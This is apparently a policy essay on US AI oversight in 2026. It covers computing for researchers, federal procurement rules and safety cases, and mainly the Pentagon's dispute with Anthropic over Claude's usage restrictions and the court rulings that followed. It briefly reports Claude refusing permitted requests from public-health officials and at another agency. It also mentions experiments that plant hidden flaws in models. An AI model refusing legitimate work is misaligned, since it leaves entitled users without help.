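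The centre's secrecy may matter more than the range of subjects it tests. Even if it tested only for cyber-attacks, it could give banks and hospitals useful information by publishing its findings. The centre already had its security mission when it was publishing more than it did in late 2026, so the mission alone does not explain the secrecy. Political control and the lack of a permanent director seem at least as likely to be responsible.

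### Computing for researchers outside the companies

Testing a model from the outside takes modest computing power, but training one, or retraining it many times to see whether a safety method works, takes much more than most universities own. In 2024 NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators access to specialised chips, remote computers and datasets for their own AI experiments, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026).

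The case for public money has to rest on the published research that computing makes possible. Computing itself is not a public good, because two teams can't use the same chip for the same hour and its owner can turn away people who don't pay. Obernolte worries that without public support, advanced research will happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

Obernolte's CREATE AI Act would make the NAIRR permanent. MeriTalk reported in January 2026 that the bill had been stuck in committee since March 2025. In June, at the meeting that approved the testing centre's bill, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for his measure to put the NAIRR into law. Like the centre's bill, it would not provide the money. A funding gap is especially disruptive to computing because a training run that loses its computers halfway through may have to start again.

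Obernolte says the resource would help people develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but safety researchers would share it with everyone else. Suppose a public resource provided $100M of computing a year and gave 3% of it to safety projects. If those researchers could have obtained a third of their $3M elsewhere, only $2M would be additional. A government that cared only about safety could get the same effect by giving those teams $2M of computing directly. The $97M for other projects would have to be justified by its benefits to medicine, climate science and the rest of AI research.

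More computing would not give researchers access to the internals of companies' best models either, and AI Forge may have the same problem. The NAIRR is therefore most useful to safety researchers for experiments that need many copies of a model with public weights. For example, researchers could train one hundred versions with a hidden flaw and check how many a new method catches.

The Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department, uses AI to speed up science. It competes with the NAIRR for some of the same researchers and computers, but the government chooses its goals, whereas researchers using the NAIRR can bring their own questions. NIST (2026) announced that it joined the mission in August 2026 through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. NIST runs these centres with MITRE, the non-profit that also manages the CVE catalogue.

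Spending on AI for science can help protect people without making AI itself safer. For example, an AI system that helps a water company spot intruders in its network better protects the town's water supply, but someone still has to find out how often the system misses an intruder and whether an attacker could trick it into shutting off the pumps.

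## Pentagon and federal purchases of AI

Federal agencies can refuse to buy an AI model that NIST's testers warn is dangerous. Their purchasing rules cover testing, security, price, political neutrality and permitted use, but only some of those rules make AI safer. Agencies can also press companies to loosen their safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. When the company refused, the Pentagon banned its products from the military supply chain. The ban was still in force in late November.

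### Six steps in a contract

Suppose a public hospital wants an AI system to summarise patients' records, and its main worry is that a summary will leave out a drug allergy. A contract could deal with this in six steps, each of which can fail:

| Step | In the hospital's contract | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system may omit a recorded allergy in at most one summary in 1,000 | Nobody thought to mention doses, so the system can get those wrong |
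| Evidence from the vendor | Test results and a description of how the system works | The vendor leaves out its worst results |
| Independent test | A laboratory tries the system on records the vendor has never seen | The test records are tidier than real ones |
| Acceptance | The hospital pays only if the system passes | Managers are behind schedule and waive the requirement, as agencies did with the Orange Book |
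| Monitoring | Staff check a random sample of summaries every month | The vendor changes the model between checks without telling anyone |
| Remedy | The vendor fixes faults at its own cost or loses the contract | The hospital has no other supplier and can't manage without the system |

The independent test has to be large. If a system omits allergies at a rate p, then

chance of no omissions in n summaries = (1 − p)^n

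A system at the limit of one omission in 1,000 summaries has a 5% chance of producing about 3,000 summaries without an omission, so the laboratory needs roughly that many clean results to be reasonably confident that the system meets the limit. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each summary, that is 500 hours of work. Testing against a limit of one in 100,000 would take 50,000 hours.

The remedy's expected cost to the vendor has to exceed what the vendor saves by ignoring a fault. Suppose a fault costs $2M to fix and the hospital can withhold $5M if it finds the fault. With a 30% chance of detection, the vendor's expected loss is $1.5M, so leaving the fault in is cheaper than fixing it. The hospital needs a better than 40% chance of finding the fault to make fixing it the cheaper choice.

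### What a safety case would add

Testing alone can rarely show that a disaster is unlikely enough, so engineers in fields such as nuclear power and defence also use safety cases. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a traditional safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

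The hospital's vendor might argue that its system omits at most one allergy in 1,000, and that a pharmacist who checks prescriptions against the original records misses at most one in 100 of those omissions. If the two errors are independent, at most one allergy in 100,000 gets past both. The hospital can check each claim separately, using about 3,000 summaries for the first and 300 prescriptions for the second. It can also see the argument's weak point, which is that a pharmacist who comes to trust the summaries may stop opening the original records.

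Nicolai, in a 2024 project for an AI governance course, proposed that governments ask for safety cases without changing their procurement rules. The vendor would submit a safety case as evidence, and the independent tester would look for flaws in it. The contract could require a new version whenever the model or its use changed. But an agency without its own engineers may not be able to tell whether a persuasive safety case is sound.

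Engineers often use safety integrity levels to express how safe a system must be. The lowest level allows a safety function to fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest only 0.001 to 0.01%. Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, argue that elected representatives and regulators should set such thresholds and engineers should then measure whether a system meets them. In their view, AI companies have taken over both jobs. Companies now use the term "safety case" for claims like "this model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a probability, use or environment.

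Khlaaf and West think that military demand lowers the thresholds further. They argue that fear of losing a race with China leads officials to accept AI systems based on general tests that reveal little about how the systems would perform in war. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was meant to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence, but it looked at their general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for rapid experiments. An aviation regulator, by contrast, certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Because military standards often influence civilian ones, lower thresholds in the armed forces could later spread to power stations and hospitals.

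This critique is about methods and does not show that military AI has caused more accidents than older systems would have. General tests are also useful because they can reveal a danger that nobody thought to put in the specification. But a commander cannot tell from a good score on a general test how often a model will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

### The federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets AI rules for federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can use. Congress adds rules for the Pentagon in its yearly defence authorisation acts.

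| Rule | What it asks for | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Tests before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI | Safety |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Competition, control of government data, freedom to change supplier, a preference for American AI | Mostly price and competition, with some privacy and performance terms |
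| OMB memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral | Political neutrality, and partly accuracy |
| GSA agreements (from August 2025) | AI assistants at a token price, in some cases $1 per agency | Price |
| GSA draft contract clause (March 2026) | A licence for any lawful government purpose, incident reports, limits on foreign AI | Permitted use and security |
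| Defence authorisation act for 2024 | Rewards for people who find flaws in AI models the Pentagon uses | Security |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Security standards for AI suppliers, and a common way to assess models | Security and safety |
| Pentagon AI strategy memorandum (January 2026) | "Any lawful use" in every contract for AI services | Permitted use |

M-25-21 comes closest to the hospital's six steps. It covers AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but has to report the waiver to OMB. This improves on the "C2 by '92" policy, which let agencies exempt themselves without telling any central body. But M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, so it gives no protection where the Pentagon uses AI in combat.

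The 2026 defence act partly covers the protection of model weights, which AI Forge mostly left out. It required the Pentagon to develop standards against tampering, insider threats and model theft, and to write them into its contracts. This could lead companies to protect their model weights better.

Other rules do little for safety, and some may work against it. Requiring a model to be politically neutral does not prevent it from leaking patients' records. An agency that pays $1 for an AI assistant has almost no payment to withhold if the assistant fails. The first draft of GSA's clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies, extending the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" to civilian agencies.

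### How the Pentagon's demands changed Claude's terms

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200M each. The money was for using AI in the department, not for safety research. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic, mostly from undisputed facts.

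The government had already raised Anthropic's security standards, or at least checked them thoroughly. It vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it themselves before anyone uses it in operations.

Over the same period, Anthropic loosened its restrictions for the military. Its ordinary terms forbid many uses, and its commercial software can intervene when it detects a harmful request. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, can record how risky a request looks but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the record. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

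Loosening a restriction can also be good for safety. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Public health officials have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and a refusal designed for anonymous members of the public could slow their work.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon could in principle have tested the first claim, but not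 the second, which was about what the law ought to forbid.

The two restrictions were hard to enforce because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or switch a model off once it was in place. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a contractor.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military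 contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had by then accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and would keep its own safeguards running. But its contract allowed all lawful purposes, and the wording it published barred the system from directing weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. A future defence secretary could relax that limit by changing the policy. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, and OpenAI's safeguards may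 have made it better able to notice misuse than Anthropic had been.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government has a good argument even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei, and Congress can restrict surveillance or ban a weapon. If every supplier could forbid lawful operations it disliked, officers would have to learn a different set of private rules for each piece of software, and they might discover a disagreement during a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would need to call the company in real time to get an exception.

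Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military which depends on an AI system cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

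In practice, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret. The law can also lag behind the technology. Officials might legally obtain people's location histories, purchases and social media posts from different sources, and an AI system could combine them into detailed records of millions of people's lives. A law against this would be better than a clause in one company's contract, because the Pentagon can buy from another company. Until Congress passes such a law, the clause may be the only protection, though a weak one.

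Khlaaf and West think technologists should measure risks and elected authorities should decide which to accept. Their view partly supports each side. It counts against Anthropic having the last word on autonomous weapons, but it also means the Pentagon should say how many errors it would accept and find out whether Claude makes more. A safety case for a particular weapon would have required both sides to do this.

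The argument for elected control justifies buying from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but not punishing companies for unrelated dealings with Anthropic. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that under Hegseth's announcement, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

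### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
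| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, and the government later dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. Lin also noted that Michael had kept negotiating, writing to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that "we are very close here". The government later discussed how to use Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, in sensitive work.

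The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law and reached the opposite result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It pointed to Claude's refusals at one agency and to evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. It also accepted that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched an installed model. The majority also found that the ban resulted from the rejected contract term, not from Anthropic's advocacy.

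The evidence about Anthropic's objection is disputed. In the California case, Michael described an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use in question.

The majority's reasoning about unpredictability would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box". The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without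 protection would now also count as a supply chain risk.

Both rulings affect contractors. They can use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but contracts with the relevant clauses may require them to report where they use it on military work and to remove it when a contracting officer tells them to.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to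 rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side seems ready to settle. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news story, quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic remained a risk because it would not allow uses such as weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's order.

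### How much leverage the Pentagon had

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July. The Pentagon's $200 million is about 0.3% of that. By contrast, the government was the only customer for the first integrated circuits.

Even 0.3% overstates the contract's share of Anthropic's revenue, because $200M was the most the Pentagon could spend over two years. If it had spent the full amount at an even rate, the contract would have brought in $100M a year, or about 0.15% of revenue. The share was larger when Hegseth made his threat, but still only about 0.7%, based on the annualised revenue of $14 billion that Anthropic had reported that February. No sensible company would have changed a policy it considered essential for so little money.

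The ban put far more than the contract at risk. If refusing a demand also costs a company some of its other customers, then

yearly cost of refusing = yearly contract revenue + s × R

where R is the company's other revenue and s is the share of it that the company loses. With R at $65 billion and s at 5%, the second term is $3.25 billion, more than 30 times what the contract could have paid in a year. The 5% is invented, but Anthropic made claims on a similar scale. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. No court has put a figure on its actual losses.

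The government also has leverage that no ordinary customer has. Only the government can grant the security clearances companies need for classified work. Its approval can reassure a bank choosing between suppliers, and a label it had never before applied to an American company can frighten that bank. It can also threaten to compel production, as Hegseth did.

This leverage was not enough to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Its revenue kept growing during the dispute, although it might have grown faster without the ban. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that the company's shares closed 17% above the offer price when they were listed on 19 November. The courts helped Anthropic by blocking the broadest measures. The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic to some extent. It gave itself six months to remove Claude,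 and the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to the story that Freedom Bunker reposted.

The Pentagon could use the same powers to make AI safer, for instance by refusing clearances to companies that do not protect their model weights. But to buy safe products, it needs suppliers to admit what their products cannot do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, refused to sell it for that purpose, and was then banned. Another supplier with similar doubts about its own model now has a reason not to disclose them.
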